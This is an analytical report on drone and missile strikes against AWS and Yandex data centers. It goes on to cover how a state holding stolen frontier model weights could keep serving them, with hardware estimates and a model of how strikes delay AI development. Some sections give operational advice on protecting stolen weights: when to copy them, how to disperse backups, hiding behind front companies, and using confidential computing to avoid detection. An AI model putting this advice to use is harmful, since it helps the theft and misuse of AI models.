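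It is hard to see how the strikes weakened American forces, since AWS customers could move their work to other regions and the US military presumably could too. The strikes may have been more useful as a warning. In October Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, told governments and funds in the region to give no money, land or energy to AI companies that Iran accuses of aiding attacks on it, or "face our enforcement". So far the warning has had limited effect. EnterpriseAM found that work on more than $100 billion of AI construction in the Gulf had continued without broad stoppages, although insurance costs had risen sharply and the Emirates were considering spreading out a planned five-gigawatt campus.

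Russia's defense ministry presented its strikes as attacks on military communications. It said the Dnipro data center, which Russia hit on 2 December, gave Ukraine's armed forces fast internet for processing intelligence and satellite images, and it made similar claims about the sites in Kyiv. CNews reported that the extent of the damage in Dnipro was still unknown.

The Council on Foreign Relations described the Yandex strikes as retaliation for the Russian ones, and The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026) also placed the first Yandex strike after Russian attacks. Retaliation is a form of punishment, so it could succeed without removing any Russian capability. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, suggested that the strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media, but others soon disputed this. If Ukraine also hoped to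 deter Russia from attacking Ukrainian data centers, the strike on Dnipro eight weeks later suggests that it failed.

The Council expected the strikes to have a minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already three to five years behind the United States and China by a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate. It still thought the strikes would set Russian AI back further. That judgment depends heavily on whether Yandex's supercomputers survived, and it appeared ten days before Yandex said they were intact.

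### Services, data, chips and models

| | AWS in the Gulf | Yandex in Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Bahrain offline since April; Emirates only partly working in September; most customers resumed in other regions | Taxis and delivery back on 19 October, payments by the end of October |
| Stored data | Data held only in one Emirati zone or only in Bahrain lost for good | 2.84% of cloud customers' data lost for good; no confirmed loss of a file on Disk |
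| Chips and buildings | AWS still replacing equipment in the Emirates after six months; next update on Bahrain due in 2027 | Two sites stopped and part of a third disabled; supercomputers idle until at least 26 October and, by Yandex's account, intact |
| Models | No loss reported | No loss reported |

Services recovered within weeks when the owner had working machines elsewhere. AWS could not reopen its Bahrain data centers, but a customer with a backup could be running again in Europe long before April. Yandex lost all or part of at least half its Russian data centers, yet it restored its main services within about three weeks by crowding them onto its remaining sites and opening new ones.

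The buildings were slower to recover than the services that ran in them. Amazon's plan to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026 did not bring back Bahrain. Money was probably not the obstacle. The war made the area dangerous to work in, and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz delayed some construction in the Gulf. AWS also had less reason to hurry once most of its customers had left. Yandex had to rebuild quickly because Russian customers had few places to go, and it could do so because it had machines to put in the new sites. If the soot had ruined its A100s, 13 days would not have been enough to replace them. (How long a state as a whole would need to recover destroyed compute is a question for a quantitative model.)

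These were also fairly small attacks. They mainly damaged four Amazon sites and three Yandex sites, and both companies had many computers left. A state trying to keep a thief from using a stolen model would attack far more of the thief's compute, and the thief would have planned for the attack.

### What a holder of stolen weights could learn from this

Yandex's cloud customers had to switch on backups themselves, and some didn't. A thief is less likely to neglect this, having only one set of files to protect and knowing its value. Sending a two-terabyte copy takes about 27 minutes over a ten-gigabit line and about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit line. The drone strikes on Yandex's sites were spread over three nights, so a thief who began copying at the first alarm would often finish before the second raid. Waiting longer is risky, because in Bahrain nobody could move anything out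 of the cloud region once it had gone offline.

Where the copies are also matters. The zones in Bahrain were meant to back each other up, but a few strikes in the same small country disabled several of them. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of disabling any given region. Three copies in the zones of one region would then all survive or all be lost, with a 50% chance of each. If the copies are in three different regions and the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is seven in eight. An offline drive in a safe would be more likely still to survive, because an attacker who doesn't know about it wouldn't target it.

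Some owners in the Gulf are already considering copies abroad. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), Oracle executive Cormac Watters described a "digital embassy", in which a provider can move a government's cloud to another country while the government keeps legal control of it. A stolen model stored this way would be safer for the thief because an attacker would have to strike a third state to reach it. But the host's spies would be close to the files, and a government that stole a model may not trust an ally with it.

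The backup also has to include the code that runs the model and, if the copy is encrypted, a key stored in a different building. A careful thief would practice restoring the model on spare machines, as companies do to prepare for a fire.

Protecting the chips is harder and costs more. After the strikes, Yandex and Oracle both kept new locations secret, and Yandex spread its cloud over sites in different parts of Russia. A thief could do the same with inference, but not so easily with large training runs. Yandex could move its three supercomputers separately because they were already separate machines, but a single cluster many times their size would be much harder to divide or relocate. Moving also interrupts computing. Even by Yandex's own account, its machines were idle for at least two weeks, so an attacker can deprive a thief of some computing time just by making him afraid to leave his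 chips where they are.

A thief could also hold some hardware in reserve. Vedomosti reported that on 2 November Vladimir Putin ordered every commercial data center operator in Russia to set aside 10 percent of its capacity for approved services that must stay up during attacks and internet shutdowns. A government could reserve capacity for a stolen model in the same way and decide beforehand which tasks come first, as Yandex did with payments. The reserve would not help with large training runs, but it could keep the most valuable uses going while the rest of the system recovered.

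The attacker would have trouble learning how much damage it had done. AWS's first estimate of hours turned into months. Yandex and T-invariant disagreed about whether the same machines had survived, and satellite pictures of a burned roof would not show whether soot had reached the boards below. The owner's account might be unreliable too, since Yandex wanted its customers to believe that its chips were safe, and a thief who wanted the strikes to stop might claim that all of his were destroyed.

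## Running a copied model on the hardware that survives

Developers of closed frontier models do not publish how many weights their models have, so an estimate of the hardware a thief needs has to start from a model whose size is public. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a convenient stand-in. Stanciuc reported on 29 October that anyone could download it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models (*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). It has 1.05 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active at a time, according to company documentation cited in Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026).

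### Fitting a trillion weights into memory

Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model with 128 specialized blocks, called experts. For each token, a router picks four of them, alongside one shared expert that always runs. The news.at article *Mistral Large 4* gives these figures and puts the active weights at 52 billion. Routing reduces the arithmetic per token to about a twentieth, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed. All the experts have to be loaded because the router may pick any of them for the next token.

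Mistral Large 4 takes up 1.05 terabytes at one byte per weight. Storing every weight in half a byte would reduce that to 525 gigabytes, but Mistral's compact version takes up 610 gigabytes because only the experts use the half-byte format and the other layers stay at one byte. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists these sizes and notes that Mistral found no loss of accuracy in its own tests of the compact version.

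The chips must also hold a cache, the model's working memory of each request. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), an analysis of a DeepSeek-style model with 671 billion weights, puts the cache at 70 kilobytes per token. At that rate, 64 simultaneous requests of about 8,000 tokens each would need roughly 37 gigabytes.

Data centers usually install accelerators in servers of eight. Digital Matters compared the memory of three Nvidia servers with the setups that developers of serving software had confirmed:

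| Eight-accelerator server | Memory | Confirmed setup for Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,128 GB | One-byte version on two servers |
| B200 | 1,440 GB | Half-byte version on one server |
| B300 | 2,100 GB | One-byte version on one server |

The one-byte version runs on sixteen H200s because eight can hold it with only about 70 gigabytes to spare. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, four B200s are enough for the half-byte version. One running copy, or instance, therefore needs between four and sixteen data center accelerators.

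A thief willing to wait longer for answers could run the model on less hardware. Volunteers have compressed it into files of 233 to 381 gigabytes, though Lautier found no public measurement of how much this reduces quality. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) reports that Hugging Face staff ran the model on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens per second. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) describes a local machine that ran Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, at 22 tokens per second with each weight stored in one byte. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) reports running a model of the 750-billion-weight class on a MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes of memory by keeping most of the model on the laptop's drive. It produced between 0.21 and 0.72 tokens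 per second, so a thousand-word answer would take from half an hour to an hour and three quarters. Strikes on data centers could not stop a government from running a stolen model at that speed.

Closed models may be much larger. Moonshot's open Kimi K3 already has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput*. A hypothetical model with ten trillion weights would take up ten terabytes at one byte per weight. Each instance would need six B300 servers, or 48 accelerators, to hold the weights with some room for the cache. Nobody outside the companies knows whether ten trillion is too high or too low, or how many tokens the newest models use for hidden reasoning before they answer.

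### What a strike leaves running

Suppose the thief owns a million accelerators and uses 16 for each instance of the trillion-weight model, or 48 for each instance of the ten-trillion-weight one.

| Share destroyed | Accelerators left | Instances at 16 each | Instances at 48 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 62,500 | 20,833 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 6,250 | 2,083 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 625 | 208 |
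| 99.9% | 1,000 | 62 | 20 |

Even if an attacker destroyed 99% of the thief's chips, a level of destruction few bombing campaigns have achieved, the thief would still have hundreds of instances of the model running.

An instance also does the work of many people at once, because the chips process requests in large batches. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* measured this in May 2026 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model with 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active at a time, as in Mistral's model. The test used GB300 racks, each with 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra accelerators, and requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. When every user received 17.6 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read, each accelerator processed about 10,200 tokens per second of input and output combined. About 1,100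 of those were output, enough to write about 65 answers at the same time. Sixteen accelerators would write about a thousand at once.

For comparison, DeepSeek's service generated 168 billion output tokens for users worldwide in a single day in February 2025, a figure repeated in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). DeepSeek said it used an average of about 227 servers with eight H800s each, or roughly 1,800 accelerators. At the GB300 rate, the 10,000 accelerators that survive a strike destroying 99 percent of the hardware could generate almost six times as many tokens in a day.

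The thief would reach that rate only with the newest chips in good working order. On R1, an older DeepSeek model, the peak rate per accelerator was 1,376 tokens per second in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, 2,965 in *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and 15,868 in *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*. At those rates, 100,000 surviving H100s would match fewer than 9,000 B300s. An attacker that hit the newest data centers first would therefore remove far more capacity than the number of chips destroyed suggests. Results also vary between tests of the same chip. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reported 22,300 output tokens per second from each eight-chip H100 server, about 2,800 per chip, with twelve servers running together and shorter requests.

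The surviving chips also need to be close together to keep their full throughput. Large services spread a model over many more chips than its size requires, because each chip then handles fewer experts and works more efficiently. According to *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026), DeepSeek spread the 256 experts of its V3 model over 320 accelerators. The chips exchange data for every token, and SemiAnalysis put the links inside a Blackwell rack at 18 times the speed of the network between machines. If a strike left a few working servers in each of a hundred damaged halls, the thief could still run most of the instances in the table but would lose much of the throughput until engineers had moved the machines together.

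To offset the loss of accelerators, the thief can slow the service down. SemiAnalysis estimated that a GB300 processes only 941 tokens per second when each user receives 50 tokens per second, less than a tenth of its rate when each user receives 18. It called its comparison between racks at the faster speed directional, because it had few measurements there. If the estimates are right, a thief who had been serving users at 50 tokens per second could lose 90 percent of its accelerators and still process about as many tokens as before by making everyone wait nearly three times as long for an answer.

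### Uses that need few instances and uses that need many

How much the loss matters depends on what the thief wanted the model for. The table below estimates how many accelerators four uses would require, based on invented demand figures. The "fast" column assumes 10,000 tokens per second per accelerator, close to the GB300 figure, and the "slow" column assumes 1,000, which could represent older chips or a much larger model.

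| Use | Daily work | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to officials | 10,000 questions of 9,000 tokens | 16 | 16 |
| Finding software flaws | 10,000 attempts of 10 million tokens | about 120 | about 1,200 |
| Mass persuasion | 100 million conversations of 9,000 tokens | about 1,000 | about 10,400 |
| Automated research | A million copies working nonstop at 160 tokens per second each | 16,000 | 160,000 |

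Advising a government takes so little computing that the only hardware needed is enough to run one copy of the model. The government could use a single server to help plan a military operation, translate intercepted messages or explain a scientific problem to weapons engineers, so no plausible strike would end these uses.

Finding flaws in software takes more tokens, because the model has to read large amounts of code and make many attempts. The figure of ten million tokens per attempt is a guess based on a chart published by Mistral, which shows models spending about two to twenty million tokens on an average coding task. *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor* (Gerke) reports a company figure that Mistral Large 4 solved 18 of 19 security challenges within 40 minutes. Such challenges are easier than finding an unknown flaw in a well-defended system, but a thief that wanted only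 a few good flaws would not need 10,000 attempts a day. It could still find them after losing 99 percent of its hardware, even on slow chips.

After a strike that destroys 99 percent of a government's compute, mass persuasion, which could mean propaganda or fraud aimed at individuals, would take up a tenth of what remains if the surviving chips are fast. If they are slow, it would take up all the remaining compute, and the government would have to choose between influencing foreign voters and breaking into foreign computers.

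Destroying compute hinders automated research most. After a 99 percent strike, fast chips would support about 600,000 of the million copies and slow chips about 60,000. AI research also depends on experiments, which mostly consist of training models and need the same accelerators that run the copies. The copies could still write proposals, but the thief would have no hardware left to test them. Pencil-and-paper research, such as mathematics, would be less affected.

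Training is the capability a strike comes closest to ending. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia accelerators, so 10,000 surviving chips networked at one site could still produce a model of that class. Frontier training runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A state with 10,000 could not repeat one in a useful time, and a state with 100,000 could attempt one only by stopping nearly all other work on its chips. Either state could still do post-training on the stolen weights.

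### Cheaper inference and smaller models

The lines between these uses shift in the thief's favor every year because better software makes old chips faster. SemiAnalysis headlined one analysis with a hundredfold improvement in serving DeepSeek V4 within 26 days, though much of such a gain comes from fixing immature software and cannot be repeated. By September, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gave about 72,000 tokens per second per accelerator on a coding workload, but it also listed a response time of zero milliseconds, which casts some doubt on its numbers.

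Models are also becoming more efficient. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on a million-token request, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth as much cache. Mistral says Large 4 used 47 percent fewer tokens per coding task than GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with nearly the same score. A thief can copy published methods like these, but changing a model's architecture usually requires retraining it.

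Let *s* be the share of accelerators that survive a strike, and suppose the computing needed for a given task falls by a factor of *g* each year. The thief returns to its old output after log(1/*s*) / log(*g*) years, even without replacing any chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy halved every nine months. If inference improved at that rate, the thief would make up a 90 percent loss in two and a half years and a 99 percent loss in five. With a tenfold improvement each year, those recoveries would take one year and two years. Progress in training image classifiers is an imperfect guide to progress in running language models, but under this formula a strike delays the thief, and the delay is shorter when efficiency improves faster.

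New hardware speeds up a stolen model only if the thief can get it. Nvidia claims that a GB300 rack processes up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as an H200 system, according to Digital Citizen. It claims up to a further 30-fold gain for the next generation, Vera Rubin, though that result was still awaiting outside review when Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* reported it. Even if these figures are too high, a few thousand smuggled new accelerators could replace a much larger number of old ones.

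Smaller models need less hardware. DeepSeek published V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, alongside the larger V4-Pro. DeepSeek says Flash comes close to Pro on reasoning problems when allowed to think for longer, but trails it on the most complex multi-step tasks. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running Flash on four AMD MI250s, accelerators from 2021, at up to 1,327 tokens per second. A thief could distill the stolen model into a student of about this size, which would run on equipment no attacker would bother to look for. The student would probably lose some of the abilities that made the original worth stealing. Distillation also takes computing power, so a careful thief would do it before any strike.

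The victim also benefits from cheaper computing. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, which makes a given capability affordable to more people, from a performance effect, which lets the same budget buy a better model. A state with intact data centers can use the performance effect to move ahead while the thief uses the access effect to recover. Recovering its old output may then be worth little to a thief that wants to win a race, though the model would be just as dangerous as a hacking tool.

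### Running the copy in another country

A government that has lost its data centers can rent someone else's. SemiAnalysis lists a retail price of $4.25 per hour for a B300 accelerator. At that price, an eight-accelerator server would cost about $25,000 a month, and 625 servers, each running one instance, would cost about $15.5 million a month, which is very little for a state at war. It would be harder to find 5,000 idle accelerators whose owner would rent them out without asking questions about the customer.

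Chinese companies have already used foreign data centers to get around a shortage at home. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips they could not import. Inference is easier to move than training, since each instance can run in a different country and needs only an internet connection to its users.

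Instead of bombing a third state, the victim can ask the host government to cut off the customer, threaten the provider with sanctions, or, where the chips are American, use export law. These measures could end the rental within days if the provider knows who the customer is and what it is running, so a thief would hide behind a front company. It could also use confidential computing, a feature of recent accelerators that keeps a machine's owner from reading what a tenant runs on it. This feature might protect models from theft, but it could also keep the provider from detecting a stolen one.

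Renting also carries risks for the thief, because the host can switch off the machines or spy on them. Rented machines suit work that the thief could tolerate losing, such as propaganda or ordinary coding. Military planning would more likely stay on a few servers at home.

### Chinese developers under export controls

China has had a shortage of advanced AI chips since October 2022, when the United States began restricting their export. Nvidia responded with weaker versions for the Chinese market, first the H800 and then the H20, but the United States later restricted those too. No state has yet had most of its accelerators bombed, but Chinese developers' experience offers a rough test of what a lack of chips slows down.

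Cuts to chips' arithmetic speed have slowed model serving less than one might expect. To run a model, chips first read the prompt, which takes a great deal of arithmetic, and then write the answer, which mostly involves fetching weights from memory. The H20 has slow arithmetic but fast memory. *Think Before You Grid-Search* calculates that on two servers of H20s, memory traffic sets the speed of writing, so the cut in arithmetic hardly matters there, but reading bears its full effect. A thief left with chips like the H20 could keep answering short questions at a good speed, but would struggle with tasks that involve reading whole libraries of code.

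The shortage affected DeepSeek's service. In February 2025, after its R1 model became famous, the company stopped accepting payments from software developers for part of the month because it lacked servers. It served each user an average of 20 to 22 tokens per second, well below what a company with spare chips could offer. It has since designed its models around the shortage, with compressed caches and experts stored at half a byte per weight. Developers with plenty of chips also want lower costs, so V4's design is only weak evidence of scarcity.

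Publishing the weights also helps, because customers and foreign clouds then run the model on their own machines. A thief who wants to keep a stolen model secret cannot do this.

The delay is easier to see in training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed its next model after failing to train it on accelerators from the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The company released V4 in the spring of 2026, more than a year after R1.

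A rough calculation suggests that DeepSeek's V4-Pro training run was about half as large as it would have been had the company kept up with the trend. The arithmetic in a training run grows with the number of active weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V4-Pro has 49 billion and was trained on 33 trillion, which makes its run about three times as large. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing behind the largest models had doubled every six months since 2010. At that pace, it would have grown about sixfold in the roughly 16 months between the two releases. The comparison leaves out post-training, on which developers now spend much more than they did, and DeepSeek may have chosen a smaller run because its methods had improved.

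The result was still a strong model. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by about three to six months in reasoning. Although Mistral can buy whatever Nvidia sells, Chinese open models rank above its Large 4 on a general capability index, according to Mistral's own model card as reported by news.at. On a cybersecurity chart that Mistral published, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 57 percent and Large 4 scored 51 percent.

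The chronic shortage slowed Chinese developers' training by months, delayed at least one release, and slowed serving without stopping it. A strike would be harsher in some ways, because those developers had time to prepare, could stockpile chips, rented others abroad, and never lost 90 percent of what they had. But they also had to train their own models, the step the shortage hurt most, which a thief with a finished model can skip.

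### Weights that work only on approved chips

All of this assumes the thief can read the files. Developers can encrypt stored weights, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them before using them, and whoever controls the server can then copy the decrypted weights from its memory.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. Nvidia has offered it in its data center accelerators since the H100. Each chip has a secret key installed at the factory, which it uses to sign a statement identifying itself and the software it is running. The developer's key server checks the statement and, if it passes, sends the key that decrypts the weights to a protected part of the machine. The server's operator sees only encrypted data. Commercial chips do not check where weights come from, so the protection fails if even one unencrypted copy is stolen from outside the system, such as from a researcher's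 machine.

If the protection holds and a government seizes a foreign data center where approved machines are running the model, it can copy the encrypted files, but only those machines hold the key. Destroying the machines would deny the government the model. Cutting their power might be enough, because they would need to get the key from the developer again when they restarted, and the developer would refuse.

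The protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that reads a server's memory traffic with less than $1,000 of equipment. They extracted the secret keys used to prove that Intel processors are genuine, and showed that an attacker could then forge the attestations that Nvidia's system relies on. Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products resist physical attacks of this kind. A state that had seized a data center could carry out such an attack, perhaps within days, so anyone hoping to deny it the model by destroying the approved machines would have to act before the key got out.

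It is not publicly known how many frontier models have this protection today. RAND recommended confidential computing for weights in 2024, and developers have tested it for inference. But training spreads a model over thousands of chips, and the researchers who work on it every day need readable weights. If OpenAI and Anthropic were as exposed in December as the Financial Times's sources said, a capable thief would probably still find a readable copy.

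## A model of strikes on national compute

A strike on data centers interrupts training more than any other use of compute, so an attacker would want to know how long the interruption would last. One researcher estimated this in 2026, in a paper and a shorter post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety. The model simulates physical attacks on American or Chinese compute and calculates how long they would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Advocates of mutual sabotage between AI powers hope the threat of such attacks would stop either side from racing ahead. The defender in the model trains every system itself rather than stealing any, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to a defender that has stolen model weights.

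### Effective compute and how the model measures delay

The model measures effective compute, which combines the arithmetic a developer's chips can do with the efficiency of its algorithms. If a new training method reaches GPT-4's performance with half the arithmetic, the developer's chips count double. The model's two targets, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each target corresponds to an amount of effective compute the defender would need for training. Nobody knows the true amounts, so the model is more useful for comparing attacks than for predicting dates.

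Three inputs produce the forecast without a strike. The first is a projection of the world's AI compute by the forecaster Romeo Dean.

The second input is each country's share of that compute and how its data centers divide it. The researcher started China at about 14 percent, using two estimates. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip China had obtained by any route, and a companion article by Nick Corvino inferred the total from the compute Chinese models need for training and use. The researcher then lowered the share to 9 percent by the date of the strike, expecting the United States to close off some imports, smuggling and remote use of foreign chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 were equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s. It considers this roughly a third of China's compute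 and 3 percent of the world's, which implies that China's share was already near 9 percent. Epoch's range for smuggling is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The third input is a formula for software progress, also from the AI Futures Project. In it, algorithms improve faster when a developer has more compute, because its researchers can run more experiments and AI assistants. A strike therefore slows the defender both by removing chips and by slowing the algorithmic improvements that would have made the remaining chips more useful.

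The researcher ran the forecast with and without a strike and compared the dates when the defender reached the target. If the strike moves that date from March 2029 to September 2030, the delay is 18 months. The researcher varied the share of compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hit chip production, whether the attacks continued, and whether the defender's government then gathered the surviving chips into one project.

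### Three levels of attack

Minimal strikes hit either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain. A few dozen sites hold most of a country's AI compute, so an attacker could in principle destroy most of it with a limited campaign. But in the model, destroying 50 to 90 percent of existing compute delayed the capability very little. The defender adds more compute each year than the year before, and the new chips are faster, so it soon makes up the loss.

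Attacks on chip production alone caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long. Only a handful of factories make and package the most advanced chips, and the researcher thought that destroying them would probably remove over 90 percent of future supply for years. These attacks work best early in the race, before the defender has installed most of the chips it needs, but an attacker would have the clearest evidence that the defender's AI is dangerous late in the race.

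Medium strikes hit both data centers and chip production. They did not raise the peak delay much, but they remained effective later in the race. In maximal strikes, the attacker also destroys 90 percent of new compute every month, indefinitely. This delayed the defender much longer, because most of the few chips still produced were never used.

A simple calculation reproduces this pattern. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of how long a pause in AI development could last, assumes that compute doubles every six months. A country with one unit of compute now would then plan to have 2^(*t*/6) units after *t* months. Destroying 90 percent of its existing compute leaves 2^(*t*/6) − 0.9. Removing 90 percent of its new supply instead leaves 1 + 0.1 × (2^(*t*/6) − 1). Doing both leaves a tenth of the planned amount. The table shows how many months later than planned the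 country reaches various levels of compute.

| Compute needed, relative to today | Planned date | Delay: 90% of existing compute destroyed | Delay: 90% of new supply lost | Delay: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | now | 6 months | none | 20 months |
| 2 times | month 6 | 3 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 4 times | month 12 | 2 months | 18 months | 20 months |
| 16 times | month 24 | under 1 month | 19 months | 20 months |

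Bombing data centers mostly delays a defender that is close to its goal, while attacking chip production mostly delays one that is far from it. Even if the attacker destroyed every data center, the defender would regain its old level of compute within six months, because it already planned to build as much in that time as it had built in total. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, every delay in the table would double. The calculation leaves out software progress and assumes that the defender can install and power the new chips on schedule.

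In the strike model, with software progress included, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The researcher estimates an overall delay of one to five years if the defender is determined to continue. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a cruder rule, equating a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. By that rule, losing 90 percent of compute should cause a similar delay of about one to two years if the defender doesn't replace it.

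The researcher counted several dozen data centers and chip plants that an attacker would have to strike to cause this delay, some of which would require separate hits on several halls or power connections. China would find this harder than the United States would. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. China also buys or smuggles many of its chips, so destroying the factories that supply the United States would reduce China's own supply.

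### New chips, pooled chips and better algorithms

In the model, the defender can recover in three ways. The government can pool surviving chips within weeks if it has the legal power. New chips take months, and better algorithms make both more productive for as long as research continues.

Pooling works because a country's leading AI project normally uses only part of the country's compute. The researcher assumed that after an attack the government would give the project nine tenths of all surviving compute and stop it from serving customers, which had at first taken 37 percent of its compute. A project with a quarter of the country's compute before the strike would therefore have had about 16 percent of the national total for research and training. If the attacker destroys half the country's compute, the project ends up with 45 percent of the old total, nearly three times its previous research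 compute. The attacker has to destroy more than 82 percent to leave the project with less research compute than before. Even a 90 percent strike leaves it with 9 percent of the old total, more than half of its previous research compute.

The quarter is an invented figure, but the model's results follow the same logic. Pooling nearly canceled the effect of a medium strike. When the attacker hit only chip production, pooling sometimes left the leading project with more compute than it would have had without the attack. A blockade of Taiwan intended to slow American AI could therefore speed up the leading American project if it persuaded Washington to take over the chips in the United States.

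In practice, pooling would be slower and less complete than a 90 percent sweep. Chips from different companies and generations don't all work well together in one training run, and surviving chips scattered across many sites are better suited to separate jobs. A government would also have to cut off businesses and hospitals that rely on AI services. For a while, the pooled project might run many small experiments rather than one large training run. Concentrating the chips afterward would also give the attacker a better target.

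Better algorithms offset the loss by reducing the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that this requirement falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. If it fell threefold a year, better algorithms alone would make up for a 90 percent loss of compute in about two years, or in one year if it fell tenfold.

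Those figures assume that the strike does not slow the research. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress, so speed varies with the square root of compute. A strike that destroys half of a defender's research compute would leave it working at 71 percent of its former speed, a 90 percent strike at 32 percent and a 99 percent strike at 10 percent. At 32 percent, the two-year recovery would take a little over six years and the one-year recovery about three. The defender would recover sooner, since it would be pooling and replacing chips in the meantime. The square root also explains why the last few percent of compute matter so much to the attacker, since going from 90 percent destroyed to 99 percent cuts the defender's research speed by two thirds.

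### If investors leave or software progress slows

The strike model assumes that the defender keeps building data centers at the planned pace while under attack, which would be very expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on AI computing this year, about 2 percent of the country's economic output. The model's author concedes that investors and insurers would hesitate to fund or insure data centers that an enemy had just shown it could destroy, and imagines the government paying instead.

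The attacks in the Gulf support both possibilities. Amazon's Bahrain region was still down half a year later, but AI construction nearby mostly continued.

Weaker investment would lengthen the delay. If the country lost 90 percent of its compute and then added new chips at only half the planned rate, it would reach four times its pre-strike level about seven months late instead of two. If nobody built anything, it would not recover this way.

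Money might also fail to buy chips quickly. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, describes chip production as the binding constraint on AI construction this year and notes that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, the cost of expanding the world's compute rises steeply if the expansion takes less than about two years. A defender could therefore probably keep its place in the queue for chips but would struggle to move up. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimated that China would need years to rebuild the supply chains behind Taiwan's chip factories, even if it controlled the factories. It also expected that losing thousands of AI experts in a war would set the field back by years. The strike model leaves out such losses because it counts only compute.

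Chips also need power, cooling and people. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, model a country's AI as depending on accelerators, electricity, water, data and skilled staff, each of which expands at its own pace. A shortage of electricity or water can hold back even a country with plenty of accelerators. The newest machines need liquid cooling and heavy electrical connections, which many older data centers lack. A defender with new chips might therefore have nowhere to run them, and each of these bottlenecks would lengthen the delay.

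China would recover more slowly than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main producer of AI chips, will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the figure could be around 1 percent if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. After a strike, China would have to rely on smuggling and on imports that the attacker and its allies could restrict further.

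Fast software progress shortens the delay, but the assumed rate of progress is harder to check than the assumption about money. Epoch warns that estimates of the yearly gain rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these assumptions would change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. If the gain were twofold a year instead of tenfold, software would take more than three times as long to make up for lost chips.

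Researchers also disagree about whether a developer can find better algorithms with few chips. Josephson's guest post for Epoch, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats this as a central question in the debate over runaway software progress. The post reported that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute and could not simply be scaled up from small versions. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a reader replied that researchers had discovered three of the biggest, including the transformer design behind nearly all current language models, in experiments that would take about an hour on one H100. The reader argued that the important question is whether small experiments can reveal what will work at large scale, even if the improvements help less in the small experiments.

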